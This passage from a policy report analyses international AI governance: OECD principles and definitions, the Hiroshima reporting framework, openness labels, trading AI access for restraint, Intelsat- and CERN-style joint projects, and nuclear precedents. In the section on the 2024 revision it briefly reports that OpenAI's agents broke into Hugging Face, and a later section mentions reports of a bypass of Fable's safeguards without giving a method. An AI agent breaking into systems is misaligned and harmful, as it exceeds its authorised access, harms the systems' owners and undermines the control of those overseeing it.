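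The OECD's members agreed that AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be explainable and open to challenge, and be secure and safe, and that someone should be accountable for it. They also agreed that governments should invest in research, widen access to data and computing, adapt their regulations, train people and cooperate with one another. Governments should consider funding open-source tools and datasets, and should share AI knowledge "as appropriate", which lets a government easily withhold its knowledge by deciding that sharing is not appropriate.

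In May 2024 ministers revised the text, partly because of generative AI. They added references to misinformation and deliberate misuse, and agreed that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. But the principles set no limit on how powerful a system may be, and they don't cover what a developer should do when a rival takes less care. The United States had endorsed the wording on override and shutdown two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the Recommendation gave the OECD no power to investigate the company or require it to change anything.

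### One definition for many laws

The OECD's definition of an AI system has probably had more practical effect than its principles. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Members revised it in November 2023 to make clear that it includes generative AI and systems without explicitly stated objectives. According to the OECD, the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use the definition in laws, regulations or guidance. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI define AI systems in almost the same words as the OECD.

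If two countries define AI differently, the same product may fall under the rules in one and not in the other. A shared definition removes this problem and makes it easier for governments to take further steps, such as accepting one another's safety test results. Suppose that five countries each require their own tests, at $5 million a set. A developer that sells in all five pays $25 million. If the countries accept one another's results, it pays $5 million, which a company with a budget of $10 million could just afford. But the governments would also have to agree on the tests and trust whoever runs them, and a shared definition doesn't help with either.

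The OECD's definition of an AI system doesn't distinguish dangerous systems from harmless ones, since it covers spam filters as well as frontier models. An agreement to limit the most capable systems would need an additional criterion, such as the amount of computation used in training or the results of particular tests.

### How shared terms and regular contact might calm a rivalry

In a trust dilemma, the OECD's work could help by preventing misunderstandings that make each side less confident of the other's restraint. It could do so in four ways:

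- **Common terms.** If two governments agree to restrict "open" models but mean different things by the word, each may think the other has cheated.
- **Comparable data.** Figures collected by the same method make a state less likely to overestimate its rival, as the United States did when it feared a German atomic bomb.
- **Regular contact.** Officials who meet several times a year can ask what a new foreign policy means before their own government reacts to it.
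- **Less regulatory divergence.** Kerry and colleagues warn that different national rules can let companies choose the most lenient country and start a race to the bottom. If the rules are similar, a government has less to gain by relaxing its own.

All of these are plausible, but it is much easier to show that the meetings took place and the reports came out than that they made any government more cautious.

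The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) provides much of the regular contact. Canada and France proposed it in 2018 as a counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the body that assesses climate science for governments. It started in 2020 with 15 members and had 29 by 2024, when it combined with the OECD's AI work in what both called an integrated partnership. The combined partnership brought together 44 governments, including India, Brazil and Singapore, which don't belong to the OECD. According to its current work plan, published by the OECD, the partnership will collect live data on computing capacity and investment and develop a policy toolkit with countries outside its membership.

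Such data mostly concern the economy. In September 2026, for example, a draft resolution from a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly cited the OECD's estimate that jobs at the highest risk of automation make up 27 per cent of employment in OECD countries (PACE, 2026). A government worried about an attack, however, wants to know what its rival is building in secret. The OECD can improve how countries count chips, but it can't make China disclose how many it has smuggled or rented.

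### What companies report about themselves

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process to agree on how companies should handle advanced AI. By October, G7 members had agreed on a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions, which built on promises the White House had obtained from leading developers. The G7 (2024) then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies follow the code.

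The resulting framework opened in February 2025. Companies fill in a structured questionnaire about how they assess and manage risks, report incidents and share information, and the OECD publishes the answers. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to be based in an eligible jurisdiction, report every year and attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, but nobody audits the answers. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that being listed by the OECD is neither an endorsement nor a certification.

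The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first batch of reports, which came from 19 organisations. A year later the number had reached only 25, according to *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil-society group that supports the process. In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version of the questionnaire, with separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use them. More than 50 organisations had already promised to complete it, according to the OECD (2026), including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral, the operator of the Paris metro and a preparatory school. Google and Anthropic, which had pledged to join the first round, were not on the list at the launch, though they may have joined since. The list also included none of the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models.

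There are few independent assessments of what the companies wrote, and the main analysis comes from the OECD itself. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) compares how 20 organisations said they identify and manage risks. The comparison can show which practices are common and give smaller companies something to copy, but it can't establish whether a company does what it claims.

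The value of such reports to a suspicious government depends on how easily a careless rival could produce them. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B is holding back, and needs to be at least two-thirds sure before it holds back too. B's companies then publish reassuring reports, which they would certainly do if B were holding back. If they would publish the same reports while racing, A has learned nothing and its estimate stays at 60 per cent. If they would do so only 30 per cent of the time while racing, the estimate rises to

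0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 83 per cent.

It reaches two-thirds if the figure is 75 per cent, so the reports don't have to be impossible to fake. A company that makes false public statements may face lawsuits in some countries, which gives the attestation some value. But B's companies can't reassure A at all if they don't report, and Chinese companies currently don't.

### What counts as open?

Governments that argue about open release often mean different things by it, and the OECD has tried to clear this up. *AI Openness* (2025), an OECD primer for policymakers approved by GPAI's members, treats openness as a spectrum. It starts from the view that "open source" is a misleading term for AI, because a model's weights are produced by training rather than written by people, as ordinary source code is.

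The primer describes a scale of how openly an AI model is released, from the Linux Foundation, an organisation that supports open-source software. At the lowest level, a developer releases the model's design, weights and basic documentation. The middle level adds important datasets and the code used to train, test and run the model, and the highest adds the raw training data and a full research paper. An attacker can do a lot of damage with only what is released at the lowest level. Outsiders who want to know why a model behaves as it does may need the higher levels, although these also make it easier for a rival to reproduce the model.

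In the OECD's data from spring 2025, more than half of the foundation models (general-purpose models that others can adapt) on the market had open weights, and the United States led in developing them, followed by China and France. The OECD counted weak and strong models equally, so its data could not show that the best open models would soon come mostly from China. Comparable figures reduce misunderstanding only if they measure what governments are worried about.

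The OECD advises developers to consider the marginal risk of a release, meaning the risk it adds beyond that already posed by closed models and other tools. But total risk can still grow if many releases each add a little. The OECD's *AI openness*, an article about the primer, calls this the "boiling frog" effect and advises using marginal risk only as part of a wider assessment. The OECD did not say how dangerous a model must be before its weights should stay private. Six months after the primer appeared, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) still found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly.

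Agreement on labels came more quickly. On 29 May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) adopted four:

| Label | Weights and code to run the model | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Released | Released | All released | Unrestricted |
| Open Source AI | Released | Released | Released, or described in detail where sharing is legally or technically impossible | Unrestricted |
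| Open Weights AI | Released | Not required | Not required | Unrestricted |
| Weights Available AI | Released | Not required | Not required | May restrict uses, places or customers |

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, helped to draft them over three months. It says the ministers set a stricter standard than its own definition of open-source AI, which allows a description of the training data in more cases.

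The G7's labels are not binding, and its ministers left the risks of openness for future work. Two months later the APEC ministers, including China's, encouraged "open-source models" in the Chengdu Statement. Under the G7's labels, that phrase would exclude a model released only as weights, although most people would have understood it to include one. China is not in the G7 and has no obligation to use its terms.

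### Does open source make countries richer?

France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, asked the OECD for a paper on the economic case for openness, and the OECD published *Benefits of AI openness* in May. Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth* reports that the paper's main statistical finding is a positive relationship between open-source AI activity and economic growth in 33 countries. The relationship is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so strong a pattern.

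The OECD used contributions to GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, as a proxy for openness, which it couldn't measure directly. The OECD's *GitHub data* explains that if a project has one contribution each from France, the United States and Pakistan, its data site credits each country with a third of the project. This measures how much code a country's programmers contribute, so a country that uses a great deal of foreign code but writes little will score low. It also reveals little about model weights, since a laboratory can publish a very powerful model with hardly any activity on GitHub.

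The relationship doesn't show that openness causes growth. Countries that are growing quickly can pay more programmers, some of whom will contribute to open projects, so growth may cause the contributions. Something else, such as strong universities, may also cause both. If ten countries with strong universities grew at 3 per cent and contributed a lot, while ten with weak universities grew at 1 per cent and contributed little, contributions and growth would rise together across the 20 countries even if the contributions had no effect. Better evidence would come from a change that raised contributions in some countries for reasons unrelated to growth, such as a new rule on the software that public offices may buy.

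The paper found that open models reached about 90 per cent of the performance of closed ones at launch and were often much cheaper. But *ОЕСР*, a summary by the Ukrainian research institute UkrINTEI, points out that closed models in the cloud are still better value for small workloads. Organisations save money by running an open model themselves only if they use it heavily and have the skills and hardware. Countries in the "Compute South" can download the weights but may never use them heavily enough to save money.

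The OECD left the risks of openness outside the paper's scope. The G7 ministers still cited the paper to support the claim that open models and software can raise gross domestic product. They may be right, but a government deciding whether to publish a dangerous model needs to compare that benefit with the harm, which the paper doesn't cover.

### The rivals who matter most

The most serious limit on the OECD's influence is that only one of the two states most likely to race each other is a member. If its committees make France and Canada more confident in each other, the danger of war hardly changes, because neither fears an attack by the other. China accepted AI principles through the G20, but it takes no part in the OECD committees that interpret them and review how countries apply them. It could adhere to the OECD's Recommendation without joining the organisation. This would have some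 value as a signal, but it would not oblige China to slow down or let anyone inspect its laboratories.

Cooperation among democracies might make Chinese officials more suspicious. The OECD presents the Hiroshima framework partly as a way to align AI with democratic values, and China's leaders could reasonably see it as an attempt by the United States and its allies to write the rules without them. There is no good evidence of how much this matters, but American chip controls surely matter far more to China than the framework, which is a questionnaire for companies.

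The OECD's work on AI also largely leaves out military uses. The Recommendation has no provision on weapons, command systems or the use of AI in war, and the officials who work on it deal mainly with digital and economic policy. Kerry and colleagues think that any wider agreement on military AI depends on the United States and China agreeing first. The OECD can do little to bring that about, even though the fear that an AI system could disable a nuclear deterrent is a large part of the case for cooperation.

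### Do standards from small groups spread?

Kerry and colleagues know these limits and still prefer small groups to a single global regulator. G7 members have similar interests, many experts and legal authority over many of the leading companies, so they can agree quickly, and larger bodies can then take up the results. If one body stalls, others can continue.

The dates give this argument some support. The seven members of the G7 produced the Hiroshima code in five months. The OECD's primer on openness took 21 months, from an outline in November 2023 to publication in August 2025, during which DeepSeek's release of R1 changed the debate. But the two efforts differed in more than size, since national leaders had made the Hiroshima code a priority. The OECD's members adopted the 2019 principles only a year after deciding to form an expert group.

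There is also good evidence that the results spread. By early 2025, 49 governments outside the G7 had joined a group of "friends" that supports the Hiroshima code. The G20 took up the 2019 principles within weeks, and the OECD's definition of an AI system entered European law.

But governments and companies have mostly adopted the parts that required little sacrifice. The friends' support brought in very few company reports, and the OECD had to simplify the questions to attract more. A country that adopts the common definition makes trade easier with everyone else who uses it, whether or not China does. However, a state that holds back on dangerous AI while its rival races gets the worst outcome in the trust dilemma. The definition's success is therefore weak evidence that limits on dangerous AI would spread the same way.

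Trade and technical standards are a better route for the OECD's ideas to reach China. Kerry and colleagues point to a joint committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC, which had members from 59 countries and had published 21 AI standards by early 2025. China is a member. Chinese companies that sell AI in Europe must also comply with the AI Act, which includes a definition that began at the OECD. This gives European regulators some influence over Chinese products, but the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

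## Could access to AI be exchanged for restraint?

A government may give up far more by accepting restraint than by adopting a shared definition or a voluntary code. If it has to abandon its own attempt to build a frontier model, it will usually want something in return. Under several proposals, leading states would therefore give other countries AI services, income, computing power or a share in decisions if those countries forgo a rival project or accept safety rules.

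Benefit sharing means giving other countries part of the gains from AI. In the race model, it makes the leader more careful by lowering enmity. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) argues that it may also make other countries less inclined to compete. A country that can count on a large part of the gains may do better by investing less in its own AI than by risking a dangerous race.

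The offer has to be something the recipient couldn't get otherwise. If American companies sell a model to anyone with a credit card, offering access to it gives countries no reason to accept restraint unless the companies also refuse to serve those that reject the deal. A discount may still be worth something to the poorest countries, where a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in January 2025.

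The recipient also needs something to give up. Kenya has no frontier project, so its promise not to start one is worth little to the United States. A promise of restraint from China would be worth a great deal, but the United States would have to share access to AI with its main rival, and Dennis and colleagues expect the political and security obstacles to be greatest in that case. So the easiest agreements to reach tend to secure the least restraint. Countries without frontier projects can still offer other kinds of help. Japan and the Netherlands, for example, help enforce American limits on China's access to chip technology.

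### Access that can be switched off

The simplest thing to offer is access to a hosted model, which gives the recipient only the model's answers. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) observe in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that the supplier keeps controls it would lose in an open release. This suits a bargain well because the supplier can cut off a country that breaks the rules, though it can also cut off one that complies.

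On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had come out three days earlier, according to the German broadcaster DW. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern and covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied. According to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026), the order made no exception for Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan or Italy, although they share intelligence with Washington.

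The government lifted the order on 30 June, but *Trump puts allies on notice* (Ya Libnan, 2026, reprinted from Axios) notes that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again when it sees fit. *Donald Trump has cut off access to the world’s best AI model* (Hindustan Times, republished from The Economist) suggests that officials mainly wanted to act against Anthropic, rather than the allies, after reports of a way round Fable's safeguards, and found export controls convenient. If so, a recipient needs more than the leader's goodwill, since a quarrel between the supplier and its own government can end the service just as quickly.

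Britain faced a milder form of the problem later in the year. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI, the British testing institute, until the US government had tested them. Anthropic did not provide its Mythos 5.1, though AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In October the US government still hadn't published the framework behind such decisions, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that it was unknown whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

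A country that gives up its own AI project in exchange for hosted access to the leader's models has to trust the leader to maintain that access. Suppose the country values reliable access at 10, its own project at 6, and having neither at 0. If it thinks the leader will keep its word with probability *p*, the bargain is worth 10*p*, so accepting is better only if *p* is above 60 per cent. If the country could fall back on an open-weight model worth 4, the bargain would be worth 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*), which exceeds 6 once *p* is above one third. Open models therefore make it safer to depend on closed ones. They also give the supplier less leverage, because a country that lost access for breaking the rules would lose 6 instead of 10.

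European governments responded to the June order by reducing their dependence on American technology. French and German intelligence agencies partnered with European companies. The European Commission still wanted access to Mythos, but its spokesman said European legislation was "not up for negotiation". A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments would use American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". Few governments could build anything close to the frontier soon, so this is not yet a new race, but it shows little of the restraint that shared access is supposed to produce.

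### Computing power and money

A leader could instead subsidise compute by giving away chips or paying for data centre time. A country that receives chips can keep using them whatever the donor does next, and can train whatever it likes. Rented time is more like a hosted model, because the provider can increase, reduce or stop it. Dennis and colleagues suggest that providers could also check what kind of work their customers run, to make sure nobody trains a dangerous system on shared machines.

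The recipient of rented compute has to trust the data centre's host country and the government that licenses its chips, as well as the donor. Chinese companies discovered this when the American rule on remote access took effect in November 2026. Data centres already supplying them with large amounts of compute had 90 days to obtain licences, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that the restrictions could push Zhipu's GLM-5.5 back from November into 2027. It also cites a person familiar with Moonshot, who said the company's major releases could come more than a year apart, instead of about six months, if it lost all its overseas compute. WilmerHale says American agencies were divided over whether to issue the rule, so a customer could hardly have predicted it.

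These companies had no bargain with Washington, but their case shows that access to compute is strong leverage. It also shows that the likely response is to turn to Huawei's chips.

Compute is an awkward reward for restraint because the recipient could use it for a rival project. A cautious donor would attach conditions, such as a ban on training competing models or a requirement to use only the donor's cloud. Dennis and colleagues warn that such terms could leave the recipient less able to develop its own technology, and that if the donor later withdrew, the recipient could end up worse off than if it had never taken part.

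Offering money instead of access to AI avoids this problem, because a country can spend money on schools or hospitals as easily as on AI, and receiving it doesn't by itself make anybody better at hacking. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal from 2019, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. A company that pledged a tenth of its annual profits above $1 trillion and then made $2 trillion in a year would owe $100 billion, or about $12 for each person in the world. Most countries would welcome this, but it would be too little to decide whether they build their own AI. A government with a serious AI project would want a much larger share.

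A donor can't take back money it has already paid, but it can stop paying, and the temptation to stop grows with the sums involved. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised the rest to its non-profit parent, but it removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring, before any windfall had arrived. Governments have also given less than they were asked to. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on foreign aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 donors in the OECD exceeded that. A fund that already owned shares in AI companies and paid the dividends to other countries would depend less on future generosity, although the companies' home governments could still tax or seize the shares or dividends.

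### Civilian reactors in return for inspections

Dennis and colleagues suggest that the United States could offer an AI version of Atoms for Peace, whose members would commit to safe development and not pass the most dangerous models to outsiders. President Eisenhower proposed the original to the United Nations in December 1953. The United States then signed agreements with dozens of countries, supplied research reactors and fuel, and trained foreign scientists. In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear technology.

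The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 made the exchange explicit. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, but had to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire any. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology and required members to help them with it if they could. The members without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors measure, seal and film it and check that none has gone missing.

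About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The trade in reactors only partly explains why there are so few, because countries such as West Germany and Japan also relied on American protection. But the trade gave the United States something to withhold. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons programmes, partly by threatening to end civilian nuclear cooperation, and both backed down.

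Atoms for Peace also spread knowledge that was useful for weapons. At a conference in Geneva in 1955, governments published formerly secret research, including methods for extracting plutonium from used fuel. American laboratories also trained more than a thousand Indian scientists. Canada gave India a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use them peacefully but didn't have to accept inspections. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor and called the explosion peaceful.

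Inspections helped but did not always work. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites, and inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Scholars disagree about the overall effect. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they later faced a threat. Nicholas Miller replied in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Such programmes bring technical skill, but they also attract attention and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

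The trade would probably be harder to arrange for AI. Fuel for power reactors usually contains less than 5 per cent uranium-235, whereas a weapon needs around 90 per cent, so suppliers can provide useful fuel that is far from weapons grade. But an AI model that helps engineers find and repair weaknesses in software can help attackers find the same weaknesses. AI also has no equivalent of plutonium for inspectors to count. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers how control of compute could support AI versions of the IAEA and the NPT, since large training runs need many chips.

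The nuclear bargain also mostly bound countries without nuclear weapons. It did nothing to slow the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had to negotiate their own limits separately. An AI version might similarly keep dozens of countries from starting frontier projects while the two leading countries kept racing.

### Shares and votes in a satellite system

Joint ownership goes further than a supply contract, because the recipient gets shares, a say in decisions and often the technology itself. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might prepare for advanced AI, discusses an example in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, ran the first global system of communications satellites.

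The United States led in communications satellites in the early 1960s and could have built a system alone. But it wanted to win over developing countries before the Soviet Union did, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries. In August 1964 it signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested capital and paid for the service. In exchange, they got a return on their investment, free access to the system's inventions and technical data, and contracts for their companies if the price and quality were competitive.

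Votes depended on use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic.

| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1 per cent at first, never below 50.5 per cent | At most 40 per cent |
| Management | COMSAT, a private American company created for the purpose | Intelsat itself, after a transition that lasted until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed under a set procedure |

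The United States had a majority of the votes but could not decide everything alone. For 14 kinds of important decision, it needed a further 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra share needed for some decisions, such as budgets and launches, fell to 8.5 per cent, so that Europe couldn't block them for ever. In practice, members settled most questions unanimously.

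By 1969 the satellites covered the globe, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. It became a private company in 2001.

Forethought thinks this could work for AGI because it would leave the United States in charge while giving its allies real influence. The interim agreement took only two years to negotiate because a few friendly countries settled the urgent questions and postponed the rest. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* develops the idea into a concrete plan, in which a small group of democracies would found the project, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and members would ban training frontier models anywhere else.

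The comparison with Intelsat is weakest for military uses. Armed forces could build their own satellite systems and leave Intelsat to carry telephone calls and television, but the most valuable AGI system would probably also be the most useful for war. Export rules made it hard even for Intelsat to get technical information from American military programmes. Forethought therefore suggests giving a small group of founders full access to the technology and a larger group of members less access.

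Intelsat's ban on rivals also strengthened European governments' desire for independence, which shared ownership hadn't removed. When France and West Germany needed an American rocket to launch their Symphonie satellite in the 1970s, the United States agreed on condition that they didn't use the satellite to compete commercially with Intelsat. This helped persuade European governments to pay for a rocket of their own, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

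A looser form of joint ownership needs no new organisation. Governments, pension funds and citizens around the world could buy shares in the leading AI companies. This would spread the profits, and foreign shareholders would lose money if their own country sabotaged the companies' work. But few of them would have much say in how a company was run, and they would have to trust its home country not to confiscate their shares once it became powerful.

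### A CERN for AI

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for joint research. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954 because none could easily afford the largest machines alone. Each member has one vote in its council and pays roughly in proportion to national income. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Because the results were public and hard to turn into weapons, members had little reason to fear that one of them would exploit a discovery at the others' expense.

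A laboratory for AI safety research could keep most of these rules. Lewis Ho and colleagues proposed one in 2023 that would have generous compute and access to advanced models. They warned that companies might not let outsiders study their best models, and that the laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them. Neither problem seems serious enough to rule out the idea. But nobody would have to give up a rival project, so the laboratory could make AI safer and still not slow the race.

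Other versions would build the most capable models themselves. In February 2025 the European Commission likened its planned "AI gigafactories" to a CERN for AI, because scientists and companies would share the machines to train very large models. This would help Europe catch up, but it would also add a competitor to the race. A 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis would end the race, if everyone obeyed, by giving a multinational consortium the exclusive right to develop advanced AI and banning such work everywhere else.

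A laboratory that builds frontier models would have little in common with CERN. It couldn't publish its results without giving the technology to every outsider, and it couldn't easily exclude military uses. It would also cost far more. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2027 the compute for a single training run could cost $1 billion, nearly as much as CERN spends in a year.

### When the leader no longer needs its partners

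A partner may lose its bargaining power by restraining itself. Suppose sharing access to its AI reduces the leader's benefit by 2 units a year, while the partner's restraint adds 5 as long as the partner could still build a rival system. The leader then gains 3 a year by keeping its promise to share. After several years, the partner's best engineers have moved abroad, its data centres are out of date, and its restraint adds only 1. The leader now does better by breaking the promise. A partner that foresees this may refuse the bargain at the start, or accept it and keep a secret project in reserve.

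Britain had a similar experience with the atomic bomb. It merged its research with the Manhattan Project in 1943, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue the cooperation after the war. Congress ended it by law in 1946, and Britain went on to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers* notes that the United States resumed nuclear cooperation after Britain had developed its own technology. Other allies could reasonably conclude that they would get better terms by building a rival project than by showing restraint.

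Proponents reply that some allies have leverage that doesn't depend on a rival AI project. Forethought points out that the United States relies on TSMC in Taiwan to make its chips and on ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that make them, whereas it never relied on foreign suppliers in this way for satellites. If the United States broke its promises, the Dutch could stop exporting the machines. This argument works well for the Netherlands, but most countries supply nothing so hard to replace. Even the Dutch would lose leverage if the United States built up its own industry or already had all the chips it needed.

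Intelsat shows another way to deal with a temporarily strong leader. The Europeans accepted American control in 1964 in return for a commitment to negotiate a new agreement later, when they expected to be in a better position. They had one by 1973. An AI agreement could likewise give the leader most of the votes at first and fewer later. But the Europeans' position improved because their technology was catching up. If the leader in AI pulls further ahead, it will have no need to keep its promise to give up votes.

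Partners can also make the exchange in small steps. If one side provides chips or income each year in return for that year's restraint, neither side can cheat the other out of much. This works badly if one side can gain a decisive advantage within a single step.

### One project, and the states outside it

Forethought wants a joint project to have a monopoly on AGI, at least for a time. This would give the project the extra time that Bostrom wanted a careful leader to have. But whoever controlled the only AGI could also use it to dominate everyone else, including the project's other members.

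Votes offer limited protection. With 52 per cent of them, the United States could take ordinary decisions alone, and its allies could at most block the important ones. Even that depends on the people who run the system obeying the rules. If the data centres were in Texas, an American president could send troops to seize them, and the project's own managers might be able to take control without troops. A monopoly also means that everyone depends on one design, with no independently built system to oppose it if it is flawed.

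Forethought's plan divides control over the chips and the model's weights among the members. Suppose five countries each hold one part of a digital key, and it takes four parts to run the model. No country could use the model alone, and any two could stop the others from using it. But two members could also halt the project during a dispute, and the key would offer no protection once someone had copied the unlocked weights.

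The stronger reply is that if the United States would otherwise build AGI alone, foreign members with access to the project would make it harder for one government to misuse the system unnoticed. This is persuasive only if AI development will end up in a single project anyway. Forethought's report on Intelsat leaves open whether such centralisation is desirable, and accepts that its model would be irrelevant if centralisation were both harmful and avoidable.

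Adding members also adds people who could leak or steal the technology. In the forum discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one reader suspected that a multilateral project could hardly prevent leaks and theft, and thought this might be reason enough to reject the idea. Strict security would help, but if it keeps members from seeing what the project is doing, they can't check that nobody is abusing it.

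States outside the project might race harder. China would see the United States combine its lead with its allies' money, researchers and chip industry, and then declare everyone else's frontier models illegal. By Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, a lagging state would consider an attack at that point. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by launching a rival system in 1971, which stayed small and threatened nobody. But the Soviets had little need for international satellites, since most of their long-distance calls were domestic, and going without them did not endanger the country's survival.

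Forethought therefore proposes that the project share some of its benefits with non-members, especially those with nuclear weapons, and perhaps offer a more limited membership later. This could reassure China that it would not be poor, but would do less to reassure it about its safety, because the project's members would still control the technology and could stop the payments.

*Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short forum essay, argues for a shared programme under oversight that all sides could verify. It recommends starting with modest steps and making them more demanding over time, but does not explain what would persuade the leaders to take the first one. Including China from the start would do the most to reduce the danger of war, but would make agreement much slower. In 1962 American officials kept the satellite negotiations out of the United Nations partly because they expected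 the Soviet Union to delay them. China stayed outside the NPT until 1992, 28 years after its first nuclear test, and did not have to give up any weapons when it joined.

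## What can rivals share without making each other more dangerous?

The United States and China are unlikely to build advanced AI together, but an accident in one country could harm the other. Each therefore has a selfish reason to help the other avoid accidents, as long as the help doesn't make its rival much stronger. The United States faced the same choice over nuclear weapons during the Cold War and made two very different offers to the Soviet Union.

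### Locks for a rival's weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until somebody enters a code. The United States began fitting PALs in the early 1960s, mainly to weapons it kept in Europe, where a rogue officer or an allied government might otherwise have used one without the president's permission. American officials realised they would be safer if Soviet weapons had locks too. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the devices in a public speech, partly so that Moscow would hear. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons themselves.

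Washington was less forthcoming with some other countries. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, studied its decisions in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024).

| Country | Period | What the United States shared | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Early 1960s | The basic design of early PALs | Details of its warheads |
| Russia | 1990s | Equipment, money and joint work to guard warheads and nuclear material | Details of its warheads |
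| China | 1990s | Some contact between weapons laboratories | PALs |
| Pakistan | After 2001 | Fences, detectors and training for guards | PALs |

Ding attributes much of the difference to the technology. By the 1990s, American engineers were building PALs deep inside the warhead, so that a thief couldn't bypass the lock without ruining the weapon. Nobody could fully explain such a device without discussing how the warhead worked. Complex safety systems also depend on tacit knowledge, which engineers pick up by working together and can't easily write down. To pass it on, a country has to let its experts spend a long time with a rival's, and the two groups need to trust each other not to pry.

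American and Russian weapons scientists had begun to build that trust before the Soviet Union collapsed. Contacts between American and Chinese laboratories started only in 1994 and broke down a few years later amid accusations of Chinese spying.

Politics also explains some of this. Russia in the 1990s was poor and no longer an enemy, and American lawyers doubted whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed the United States to give Pakistan any device that was part of a weapon. But the simplicity of the early locks explains the disclosure of 1962 better than politics alone does, because relations with Moscow were then about as bad as they ever got.

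Even sharing locks for nuclear weapons can cause problems. Pakistani officials worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. Some Americans worried that good locks would make Pakistan feel safe enough to keep its weapons assembled and ready to fire. Stafford and colleagues describe this kind of risk compensation for AI.

If complex help depends on trust between experts, countries need to maintain contact long before they know what they will want to share. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who led much of the work with Russia, later tried this with China. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a programme that Stanford University ran with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, partly on how to keep nuclear and radioactive material from terrorists. The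 American and Chinese governments also opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. Their official cooperation has since lapsed, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks. In July 2026, NTI brought experts from both countries together at the centre to keep them talking.

### Reagan's offer to share a missile shield

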